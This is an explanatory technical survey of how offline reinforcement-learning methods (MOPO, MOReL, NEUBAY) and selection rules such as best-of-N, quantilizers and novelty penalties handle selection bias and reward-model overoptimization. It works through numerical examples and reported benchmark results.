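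The theory implies a heavy penalty. If rewards are at most 1 in size and γ is 0.99, a state can be worth up to 100, and c is also 100 when u measures the distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states. This makes λ equal to 99, so an error of only 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, almost as much as the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune.

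Yu and colleagues also had no u known to bound the error, so they used the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classes this measure as a heuristic and labels it "max aleatory". Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. A perfect model of a coin toss would predict a large standard deviation, and MOPO would penalize it even though it makes no error. If all the networks confidently predicted the same wrong outcome, the penalty would be close to zero. Yu and colleagues say their measure has no theoretical guarantee, so the lower bound applies to an ideal version of MOPO, not the one they ran.

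The practical version still helped. MOPO tests it on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets, using three simulated bodies and four kinds of data. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. MOPO builds on MBPO, which has no penalty. It outscored MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets and averaged 36.7 to MBPO's 23.5. Of the six methods compared, MOPO scored highest on six datasets. But it did badly on data from a single half-trained policy, where it scored 17.8 with the two-legged walker while a method that keeps the policy close to the data scored 81.3. On one dataset that included expert runs of the hopper, imitating the data scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7.

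Two further tasks required the policy to do something that the data did not show. The dataset for the first came from a cheetah-like body running, and the new reward was for jumping. In the second an ant had run straight ahead and now had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. Yu and colleagues varied the penalty and measured the average return:

| Penalty | Cheetah jumping | Ant at 30° |
|---|---|---|
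| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | −981 | 19 |
| True model error | 3,819 | not measured |
| *Best run in the dataset* | *1,809* | *2,312* |

Both practical penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty, and MOPO did about as well as a version that used the true model error, which is unknown in practice. Removing the penalty made almost no difference with data from the cheetah's ordinary running task, where the policy had less need to go beyond the data. With MOPO, the ant could learn to run at 45 degrees but not at 60 or 90, where nothing in the dataset came close to the new task.

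### MOReL's halt state

MOReL, a method Kidambi and colleagues introduced at about the same time, uses an uncertainty cutoff to classify every state-action pair as known or unknown. Inside the model, an unknown pair sends the policy to HALT, an extra state that the policy can never leave and that gives a large negative reward at every step.

MOReL trains four networks and treats a combination of state and action as unknown if the largest distance between any two of the networks' predictions exceeds a threshold. In the theory, "known" means that the model's error is guaranteed to be below some level, so the policy's value in the altered model can exceed its true value only slightly. The disagreement threshold used in the experiments doesn't provide this guarantee, but the predicted value still never rose far above the true value during training.

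With plenty of data, the bound on the loss depends mainly on when the best policy would first reach a situation the data doesn't cover. If that happens at step T, the bound is proportional to γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, γᵀ is 0.37 for T = 100 and less than 0.01 for T = 500, so gaps in the data matter little if the best policy reaches them late.

MOReL averaged 64.4 on the 12 D4RL datasets, compared with the 36.6 that Kidambi and colleagues list for MOPO. It scored higher on all eight hopper and walker datasets and lower on the four cheetah datasets. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage in principle, because it lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states. MOReL would end the run at the first such step.

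The reward assigned after the cutoff also matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that also ends rollouts in uncertain regions, but gives zero reward from then on instead of a negative one. Zero is pessimistic only if continuing would have earned more than zero. If an agent's rewards are all negative because they count only harm, ending with zero reward would be the best available outcome, and training would push the policy toward uncertain regions.

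### Disagreement as a measure of error

Networks trained from different random initial weights tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ where they have to extrapolate, so ensemble disagreement is a natural measure of model error. Roboticists have adopted it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's method for real robots, with a penalty on the model's uncertainty.

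Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested how well disagreement tracks error. They had an ensemble trained on one of the cheetah datasets predict long sequences of steps, then compared the predictions with what really happened. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.80, so disagreement was good at telling worse predictions from better ones on familiar data. But a lower bound on the return requires Γ to be at least as large as the error, which a rank correlation can't show.

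Disagreement also misses any error that the networks share. Each network's error has a shared part and an individual part, and only the individual part makes the networks differ. Training more networks improves the estimate of the individual part but does not reveal the shared one. If the agent in the twenty-action example trained five simulators on logs in which a certain danger never occurred, all five would probably estimate its risk at zero, and the penalty would be zero too. Bastani and colleagues found that sample splitting has the same weakness.

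### NEUBAY: averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues accept that a model fitted to limited data will be wrong in places, but they question whether an agent should assume the worst about it. Many different models fit the same dataset. A pessimistic method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them, and a penalty is a softer version of this. Their method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), looks for the policy with the highest return on average over the models:

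pessimistic: choose π to maximize the minimum over models m of J(π, m)

Bayesian: choose π to maximize the average over models m of J(π, m)

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π if model m is true. Choosing the highest average is Smith and Winkler's rule applied to policies, so the agent should again expect no disappointment if the models really represent what it should believe. NEUBAY uses an ensemble of 100 networks and gives each the same weight, which is only a rough substitute for a true posterior.

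NEUBAY's policy also has a memory. In each training rollout, one randomly drawn network supplies all the outcomes, and the policy is not given its identity. The memory lets the policy learn to try an action, observe the outcome and adjust.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines over 100 pulls. The first arm pays out half the time. The dataset contains only pulls of this arm, so the networks' estimates disagree about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. A strong enough penalty makes a pessimistic agent pull the first arm every time, even if the second is far better. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm briefly and then settles on whichever pays more. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent if the second arm is bad and much better if it is good.

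For example, suppose an agent pulls the second arm ten times and switches to it for good if at least six pulls pay out. If that arm pays 20% of the time, the agent wins about 47 times in 100 pulls, compared with 50 for an agent that never leaves the first arm. If it pays 80% of the time, the agent wins about 79 times. If every payout rate is equally likely, the agent wins about 60 times on average.

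This gain comes entirely from being able to try the second arm and switch back if it does badly. With only one pull, both arms have the same expected payout of one half, and the agent could not use what it learned. An agent about to send a payment or delete a database is in a similar position. Now suppose the agent has all its pulls again, but a single failure on the second arm ends the game. Trying that arm once at the start would cut the expected wins from 50 to about 25. A Bayesian agent whose models included this rule would stay on the first arm, as a pessimistic agent would. If none of its models included the rule, it would explore as before.

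### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

Selection bias returns in another form when we move from the bandit to tasks with hundreds of steps. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually simulate only a few steps and then add an estimate of the last state's value. The network that makes this estimate is trained partly on its own predictions, and the policy favours actions whose value the network overestimates, so the errors compound. Ni and colleagues cite work by Sims and colleagues, who found that short rollouts cause this overestimation even when the model of the environment is perfect. A penalty for model uncertainty would not prevent the overestimation in that case, because there would be no uncertainty to penalize.

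NEUBAY relies on longer rollouts. After H imagined steps,

estimated value = discounted sum of H imagined rewards + γᴴ × estimated value of the last state

With γ at 0.99, the last term counts for 95% of its full size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512, so its overestimation matters less in longer rollouts. But the model's errors grow as the rollout gets longer. Ni and colleagues contain them by rescaling each network's internal features, which limits how far its prediction can move in one step. Without this, the predicted states diverged after about ten steps.

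NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement to decide where to trust the model. It ends a rollout when the disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset, then uses the estimated value of the state where the rollout stopped. Unlike MOReL, it doesn't penalize the policy for reaching that state. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, NEUBAY's 75th-percentile rollout length was 64 to 512 steps, while MOPO typically uses 1 to 5.

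When Ni and colleagues lowered the uncertainty threshold to exclude the most uncertain 10% of the dataset, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Rollouts became short, and overestimated values became the main problem.

They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It had the highest average score yet reported on seven, and three of these gains were statistically significant. On average it was behind the best earlier method in every group:

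| Group of tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robot hand and arm) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (an ant finding its way) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the last two groups, the comparison is with the best earlier model-based method. MOPO averages 70.3 in the first group, almost twice the score Yu and colleagues reported in 2020. Its early gap to MOReL may therefore have been due as much to tuning or the version of the data as to the form of the penalty.

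The results by type of data fit the bandit example fairly well. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The narrow datasets show reasonable behaviour and little else, so staying close to them is sensible.

Memory mattered less consistently than the bandit suggests. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, a version of NEUBAY that saw only the current state scored 75.8, compared with 80.1 for the full version. On the NeoRL tasks it scored 66.8, slightly more than the full version, and in AntMaze it failed almost completely. So adapting during the task is essential in some environments, but in others most of NEUBAY's performance must come from something else, such as the long rollouts.

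The most direct test of the penalty was to add one to NEUBAY and keep everything else the same. These are the average scores, leaving out the Adroit and AntMaze tasks where scores were zero:

| Strength of penalty | D4RL | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
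| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

A strong penalty hurt performance in all four groups, and a weak one made no real difference in D4RL. The test somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had chosen the other settings for that version and didn't retune them for the versions with one. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With the right penalty, the score on one hopper dataset rose from 54.2 to 105.8, but the best penalty strength varied between datasets.

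Someone with only a fixed dataset would have trouble finding that strength. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment, then reported the best results. This is common in the field, and the methods they compare against were tuned the same way. But it uses the trial and error that offline learning is supposed to avoid, and picking the best of several test results introduces some selection bias of its own. Ni and colleagues suggest using the learned models to choose the settings instead.

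The NEUBAY paper recommends its method for data of low quality or moderate coverage, when the agent can safely adapt as it goes. It says users can put the penalty back where safety is critical.

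## Limiting the search: best-of-N sampling and quantilizers

An agent that has neither a prior for shrinkage nor an error estimate for a penalty can still reduce selection bias by scoring fewer candidates. In the twenty-action example, where every action has a 10% risk, there is a 93% chance that at least one action shows no harm in its 20 runs. If the agent picks five of the twenty at random and simulates only those, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵, or about 48%. The lowest score then averages 3.0% instead of 0.4%. Some bias remains, because the true risk is 10%.

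Limiting the search leads to riskier choices when the actions differ in true risk. Suppose one of the twenty actions carries no risk. It always scores zero, but about two of the others also score zero by luck. An agent that scores all twenty and breaks ties at random picks the safe action about 38% of the time. An agent that scores only five picks it about 20% of the time, mainly because the safe action is among the five only one time in four. The true risk of the chosen action averages 6.2% with the full search and 8.0% with the smaller one.

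A smaller search can improve the choice if the simulator is badly wrong about a few candidates. In the earlier version with one dangerous action, the simulator did not reproduce that action's 50% risk, and an agent that scored all twenty actions with 200 runs each took it almost every time. An agent that scores five actions chosen at random takes the dangerous one only when it is among the five, which lowers the average risk from 50% to 20%. Unlike the corrections for sampling error, the smaller search helps here even though the agent does not know which action the simulator has wrong.

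### How true quality rises and falls with N

Most research on this trade-off concerns language models. The proposer is a model that writes several answers to a prompt, and the scorer is usually a reward model trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how best-of-N performs as N grows. Human judgments of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those to select answers. As N grew, the true quality of the selected answers rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores for them kept rising.

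Gao and colleagues expressed the strength of selection as a divergence from the proposer, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times likelier best-of-N is to return it than the proposer is. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers that best-of-N returns. To calculate it, let u be the share of the proposer's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of N draws its density is N uᴺ⁻¹, and log u averages −1/N. Therefore

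divergence = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality over a single draw closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. They settled on this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

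The gain is largest at d = α/2β, and the curve is fairly flat around that point. If the best N were 16, choosing an N four times too small or too large would lose little of the gain, since the formula would give best-of-4 about 83% of the maximum and best-of-64 about 90%. The gain would not fall to zero until N reached about 4,200.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Ordinary noise does not explain the fall. If true quality and the errors are normal and independent of each other, an answer's expected quality is the same weighted average of score and mean as in Smith and Winkler's method, so a higher score always means a better answer on average, though not by as much as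 the score suggests.

Very few such answers are needed. Suppose an answer's true quality equals u, its rank by score, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. Best-of-N then has an average true quality of N/(N + 1) × 0.99ᴺ⁺¹:

| N | Average rank by score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

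The scorer is exactly right about 99% of the answers, but the best N is only about 10.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), plain best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% accuracy and had fallen to 71.5% by N = 512. The paper's own remedy is to penalize individual unfamiliar answers.

More training data for the scorer allows a larger search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the largest gain each one achieved at any N up to 8,192. They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which true qualities are normal with standard deviation σ:

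gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence from the proposer, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer in the training data is also a possible answer to the current prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, searching harder cannot raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). Since K is close to log N − 1 for large N, N should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

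Extra data helps little, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only about 40%. This form fitted the peaks of the smallest reward model with an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990. The square root had a clearer advantage for the two larger models. The theory also explains only why the gain stops growing, not why it then falls. With the ideal scorer in Aouad and colleagues' proof, a larger search never makes the result worse, so the fall must come from the flaws of real scorers.

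### A limit on harm that does not depend on the scorer

Limiting N also gives a guarantee that holds for any scorer, however bad. Let π(a) be the probability that the proposer suggests candidate a in a single draw. Best-of-N can return a only if a appears among the N draws, and the probability of that is at most Nπ(a). If h(a) is the expected harm from a, and is never negative, then

expected harm of best-of-N ≤ sum over a of Nπ(a)h(a) = N × (expected harm of the proposer)

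*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the same N-to-one limit on probabilities to bound the effect of scoring errors.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the proposer's suggestions is harmful. With N = 16, best-of-N returns a harmful one at most 0.16% of the time. The worst possible scorer, which always ranks harmful candidates first, nearly reaches this limit, because the chance of at least one harmful candidate among 16 draws is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or 0.1599%. If scores didn't depend on harm, the rate would stay at one in 10,000, and a good scorer would lower it. With N = 1,000, the worst scorer would return a harmful candidate 9.5% of the time.

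The guarantee is useful only when harm is rare in the proposer's suggestions. If every action has a 10% risk, searching over five gives an upper limit of 50%, although the true risk is still 10%. The limit also covers only harm, so a bad scorer can still make best-of-N much less useful than the proposer alone.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a related rule in 2016, in work that Gao and colleagues list among general approaches to over-optimization. A *quantilizer* ranks the proposer's possible suggestions by score and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the proposer's relative probabilities. It acts just like the proposer when q = 1, and approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring suggestion as q approaches zero.

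Within the top fraction, the quantilizer multiplies each candidate's probability by 1/q, and outside it the probability becomes zero. The argument for best-of-N therefore applies again:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × (expected harm of the proposer)

With q = 1/16 and the same harm rate of one in 10,000, the limit is again 0.16%. To approximate this quantilizer, an agent can draw 160 candidates and pick at random among the ten with the highest scores. It picks any particular draw with probability at most 1/10, so it returns candidate a with probability at most 160π(a)/10 = 16π(a).

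A quantilizer gets better scores than best-of-N for the same limit on harm. With q = 1/16, its choice ranks above about 97% of the proposer's suggestions on average, compared with 94% for best-of-16. No rule with the same limit on probabilities can have a higher expected score, because the quantilizer already gives the top candidates as much probability as the limit allows. It needs more draws, ten times as many in this case, but with q fixed, extra draws don't loosen its limit as they would in best-of-N.

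The difference can also affect true quality. In the example where the top 1% of answers are worthless, a quantilizer with q = 1/7 has an average true quality of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for best-of-N with the best choice of N. The quantilizer returns a worthless answer 7% of the time, however many candidates it draws.

Neither rule corrects the score of the candidate it returns. If all candidates are equally good and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the score is too high by 1.77σ on average with best-of-16 and by 1.97σ with the quantilizer. An agent that needs an estimate of the risk would have to shrink the score or evaluate the candidate again.

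The guarantee assumes that 1/q times the proposer's expected harm is acceptable. If one suggestion in 100 is harmful and q is 1/16, the worst scorer can raise the rate to 16%. The guarantee also assumes that someone knows the proposer's harm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without harm. The result would apply only to the situations tested, and a proposer that is safe on ordinary tasks may not be safe on unusual ones.

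The other assumption is that harm adds up over repeated decisions. If each decision causes harm separately, the limit applies to the total. Over 1,000 decisions, a proposer with a harm rate of one in 10,000 causes 0.1 harmful outcomes on average, and the quantilizer causes at most 1.6. But harm can also come from a combination of steps that are harmless individually. Suppose an accident requires three unusual steps in a row, and the proposer would take each one time in 1,000, so that it causes the accident once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer that makes each decision separately could take each step up to 16 times as often, and so cause the accident up to 4,096 times as often. To keep the limit at 16, the agent would have to sample and rank whole plans instead of single steps.

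### Penalizing the spread of probabilities

A limit on the largest probability ratio protects against the worst scorer imaginable. If someone has measured the scorer's error on the proposer's ordinary answers, a less strict limit may be enough. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on those answers, and let w be the number of times likelier a selection rule is to return an answer than the proposer is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected answers is at most

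ε × √(average of w² over the proposer's answers)

The average of w² is one plus the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of distance from the proposer. For best-of-N it is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The average score can therefore exceed the average true quality by at most 2.9ε with N = 16 and 22ε with N = 1,000. This bound covers both model error and sampling error if ε includes both.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, built a selection method on this idea. It maximizes the expected score minus β times the chi-squared divergence. With the condition that the probabilities sum to one, the solution is

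w = max(0, 1 + (score − ν)/2β)

where ν is the constant that meets this condition. An answer's weight thus rises in a straight line with its score. Penalizing the KL divergence instead would make the weight grow exponentially, so a few answers with extreme scores could take most of the probability. The method draws answers from the proposer and accepts or rejects them at random so that they follow these weights. More draws only make this more accurate, and Huang and colleagues prove that quality does not decline as N grows.

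They also show that no selection method can fully make up for a poor scorer or a proposer that rarely gives good answers. Suppose the ideal policy always gives an answer that the proposer would give one time in 100. Then for any method there are cases where it does worse than the ideal policy by at least ¼√(100ε²), or 2.5ε. Best-of-N can match the best achievable guarantee if N is tuned and no answer is too much more likely under the ideal policy than under the proposer, but it falls short under weaker conditions. In their tests on grade-school mathematics, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the accuracy of their method rose and levelled off.

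### Choosing how hard to select

Tuning N is simpler than changing the selection rule. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the best value of N the hacking threshold. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this threshold from a sample of answers with both scores and true qualities, so someone has to know the true quality of enough answers before the agent can rely on the result.

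Khalaf and colleagues support this with a theorem that average true quality, as a function of N, either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They call reward hacking inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to keep rising, fall from the start, or fall first and then rise. They also state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose answers are good if their score ranks in the top 1% or between the 60th and 80th percentiles, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 33% of the time with N = 3, 17% with N = 15 and 63% with N = 100, so the curve changes direction twice. A single peak follows if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases. Someone tuning N should therefore test a wide range of values rather than stop at the first decline.

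They also study two ways to adjust the strength of selection more finely. Soft best-of-N draws a fixed number of answers and picks one at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. Best-of-Poisson, their own method, draws a random number of answers around a chosen average and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both still need tuning against true quality.

A single setting may not suit every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to the spread of scores for each prompt. When high scores are rare, it selects aggressively, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the few outstanding answers. It selects more cautiously when many answers score near the top, because there is less to gain from aggressive selection.

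Their method puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimates the crowding from the highest √N of them. The result sets a number α between 1 and 2, and each answer gets a weight of

(1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

where λ is a fixed setting. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N. With α = 2, the weight rises in a straight line, as in the method of Huang and colleagues. If λ is 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5 when α is close to 1. It gets 2.9 times the weight when α is 1.5, and 1.8 times when α is 2.

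Hsu and colleagues tested the methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually got worse as the number of answers grew. The chi-squared method did not, but it stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails peaked higher than the chi-squared method and did not get worse afterward. Its estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers, which rules it out for the many agents that compare only a handful of actions. The estimate also uses only the scores, so it cannot show whether the highest-scoring answers are the best.

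### The case for plain best-of-N

Sriraman and Block argue that best-of-N is better than theoretical work has suggested. They point out that in experiments from the chi-squared paper, which Block co-wrote, well-tuned best-of-N mostly gave better results than the more complicated chi-squared method, or equally good results with fewer samples.

They attribute the mismatch to how the earlier theory measured success. Huang and colleagues used the average true quality of the chosen answer. Sriraman and Block use its win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is better than a new draw from the proposer, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer's error in a similar way, by how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two answers is better. If this error is ε, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy's by at most a constant times

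N × ε × log(1/ε) + (a term for good answers too rare to find in N draws)

A larger N increases the first term and decreases the second. Sriraman and Block prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can guarantee much less than the smallest value of this sum, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

The result is less reassuring for an agent that must avoid rare disasters. An answer that occurs once in 1,000 choices can lower the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, no matter how much damage it does, but it can account for most of the expected harm. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier proofs against best-of-N relied on such rare answers with extreme true values. Win rate is a sensible measure for a chatbot whose answers people compare in pairs, but expected harm is more relevant for an agent that might delete a database, so the earlier criticism still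 applies to that agent.

Sriraman and Block also accept that best-of-N gets worse when N is too large. They propose drawing N answers and choosing at random among the top N/M, which approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The error term then depends on M instead of N, so the agent can draw more answers without increasing it. They expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice, because M needs tuning just as N does.

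### Judging answers to the same prompt

All of these methods depend on how well the scorer ranks the candidates for a single decision. The usual check, the correlation between scores and true quality over many prompts, can be misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

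The gap arises because answers to some prompts are generally better than answers to others. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge that gives higher scores to answers to easy prompts will have a good overall correlation with the reference scores, but this does not help it choose among answers to one prompt. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. This method found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

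Ties were part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave the same score to about two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Landesberg then showed the judge two answers side by side and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which made both figures better than they would be in ordinary use.

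Side-by-side comparison helped less consistently when the judge had to choose among four answers with a limited number of calls. Comparing every pair takes 6 calls for four answers and 120 for sixteen.

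## Penalizing unfamiliar answers: the "caution" experiment on language models

Best-of-N goes wrong at large N mainly because the scorer gives some unusual answers higher scores than they deserve. Drawing fewer answers, or using the chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues, makes all high-scoring answers less likely to be chosen, including the good ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues (not the group that built MOPO) propose a method called caution, which lowers each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer looks.

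### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

The method reverses an idea from research on exploration. In some video games, an agent scores no points until it has done many things right, so it needs another incentive to explore. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. They used a target network, with fixed random weights, to turn each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers for screens the agent has already seen. Its error is usually larger on screens unlike those, and the agent receives the squared error as a bonus. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, while comparable earlier methods had found about half.

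A small linear example shows why the error stays high on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each input has two features, a and b. The target computes 3a + 2b, the predictor starts out computing a − b, and b is zero in all the training inputs. Training raises the predictor's coefficient for a from 1 to 3, but leaves the coefficient for b alone, because b has no effect on these predictions. The squared error on a new input is then

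((3a − b) − (3a + 2b))² = 9b²

This is zero for inputs like the training ones and grows as b moves away from zero. A predictor that matched the target everywhere would give no signal, but ordinary training does not seem to produce one. When Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros and a few images of another digit, its error on new images of the second digit fell as they added more training examples of that digit.

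Unfamiliarity is only one of four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list. The others are randomness in what the network has to predict, a predictor too limited to learn it, and training that fails to find the best fit. If an agent earned a bonus for failing to predict the next screen, it could collect the bonus forever by watching television static. A fixed target network has no randomness, and a predictor of the same design can match it, so their method avoids two of the three unwanted causes.

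The error is also related to ensemble disagreement. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, studied infinitely wide networks with a random target. They proved that half the mean squared error of a predictor with K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks. In theory, one predictor can therefore replace an ensemble for measuring this variance. But in this limit the variance depends only on which inputs the networks trained on, so it would be the same even if every training label were wrong.

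Earlier researchers had concluded that this error was too weak a signal for penalizing unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to how the networks combined their inputs and found that a different design performed about as well as ensembles. In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) used a refined version both as a bonus for exploring and as a penalty when training on offline data.

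### The penalty on an answer

Yu and colleagues replace the random target with part of the reward model. Each layer of the reward model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, called features, which later layers use to compute the score. The target T is the output of the tenth layer, and a simpler network P learns to predict it. For a question x and an answer y with score r, the penalized score is

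r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

They trained P on up to 5,000 answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generated these answers and, later, the candidates. Nobody had to mark the training answers right or wrong. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the score.

The lower-bound argument for pessimism would apply if the penalty were always at least as large as the scorer's error, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The penalty is based on a different error, a distance between lists of numbers, which has no clear interpretation, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out. Yu and colleagues therefore rescale the scores and these distances to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

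The penalty also measures how far an answer is from Llama's usual answers, which Yu and colleagues use as a substitute for the reward model's training data, but the two may differ a lot. OpenAssistant's model card, *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, lists training data on web-based question answering, summaries, synthetic instructions and dialogue, but no set of mathematics problems. An answer can therefore be typical of Llama but of a kind that the reward model never learned to judge.

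### Results on three sets of questions

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers to each question and compared three ways of choosing one. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. They did not retrain P for these. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512:

| Choice based on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
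|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Score and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline at large N. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with N, although their own figures include a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. They calculate their reported 15.5% gain by comparing peak accuracy with the penalty to final accuracy without it. With N = 512 for both, the gain is 13.4%, or 9.6 percentage points. Someone who had already tuned N would gain only 3.3 points.

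Choosing by the penalty alone means taking the answer that looks most typical and ignoring its score. On GSM8K, using the score as well adds only about one point. On the other two sets, adding the score makes the choice worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, the highest-scoring of 512 answers is right less than 2% of the time. Choosing among many answers by the reward model's scores there is worse than ignoring the scores, and subtracting a penalty only partly corrects this. Yu and colleagues think that on harder questions the reward model relies on superficial signs of quality.

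### What the penalty detects

In one example question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer is the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, 100 pounds. One long answer used half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and arrived at 50. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, a short correct answer rose from 976th to first.

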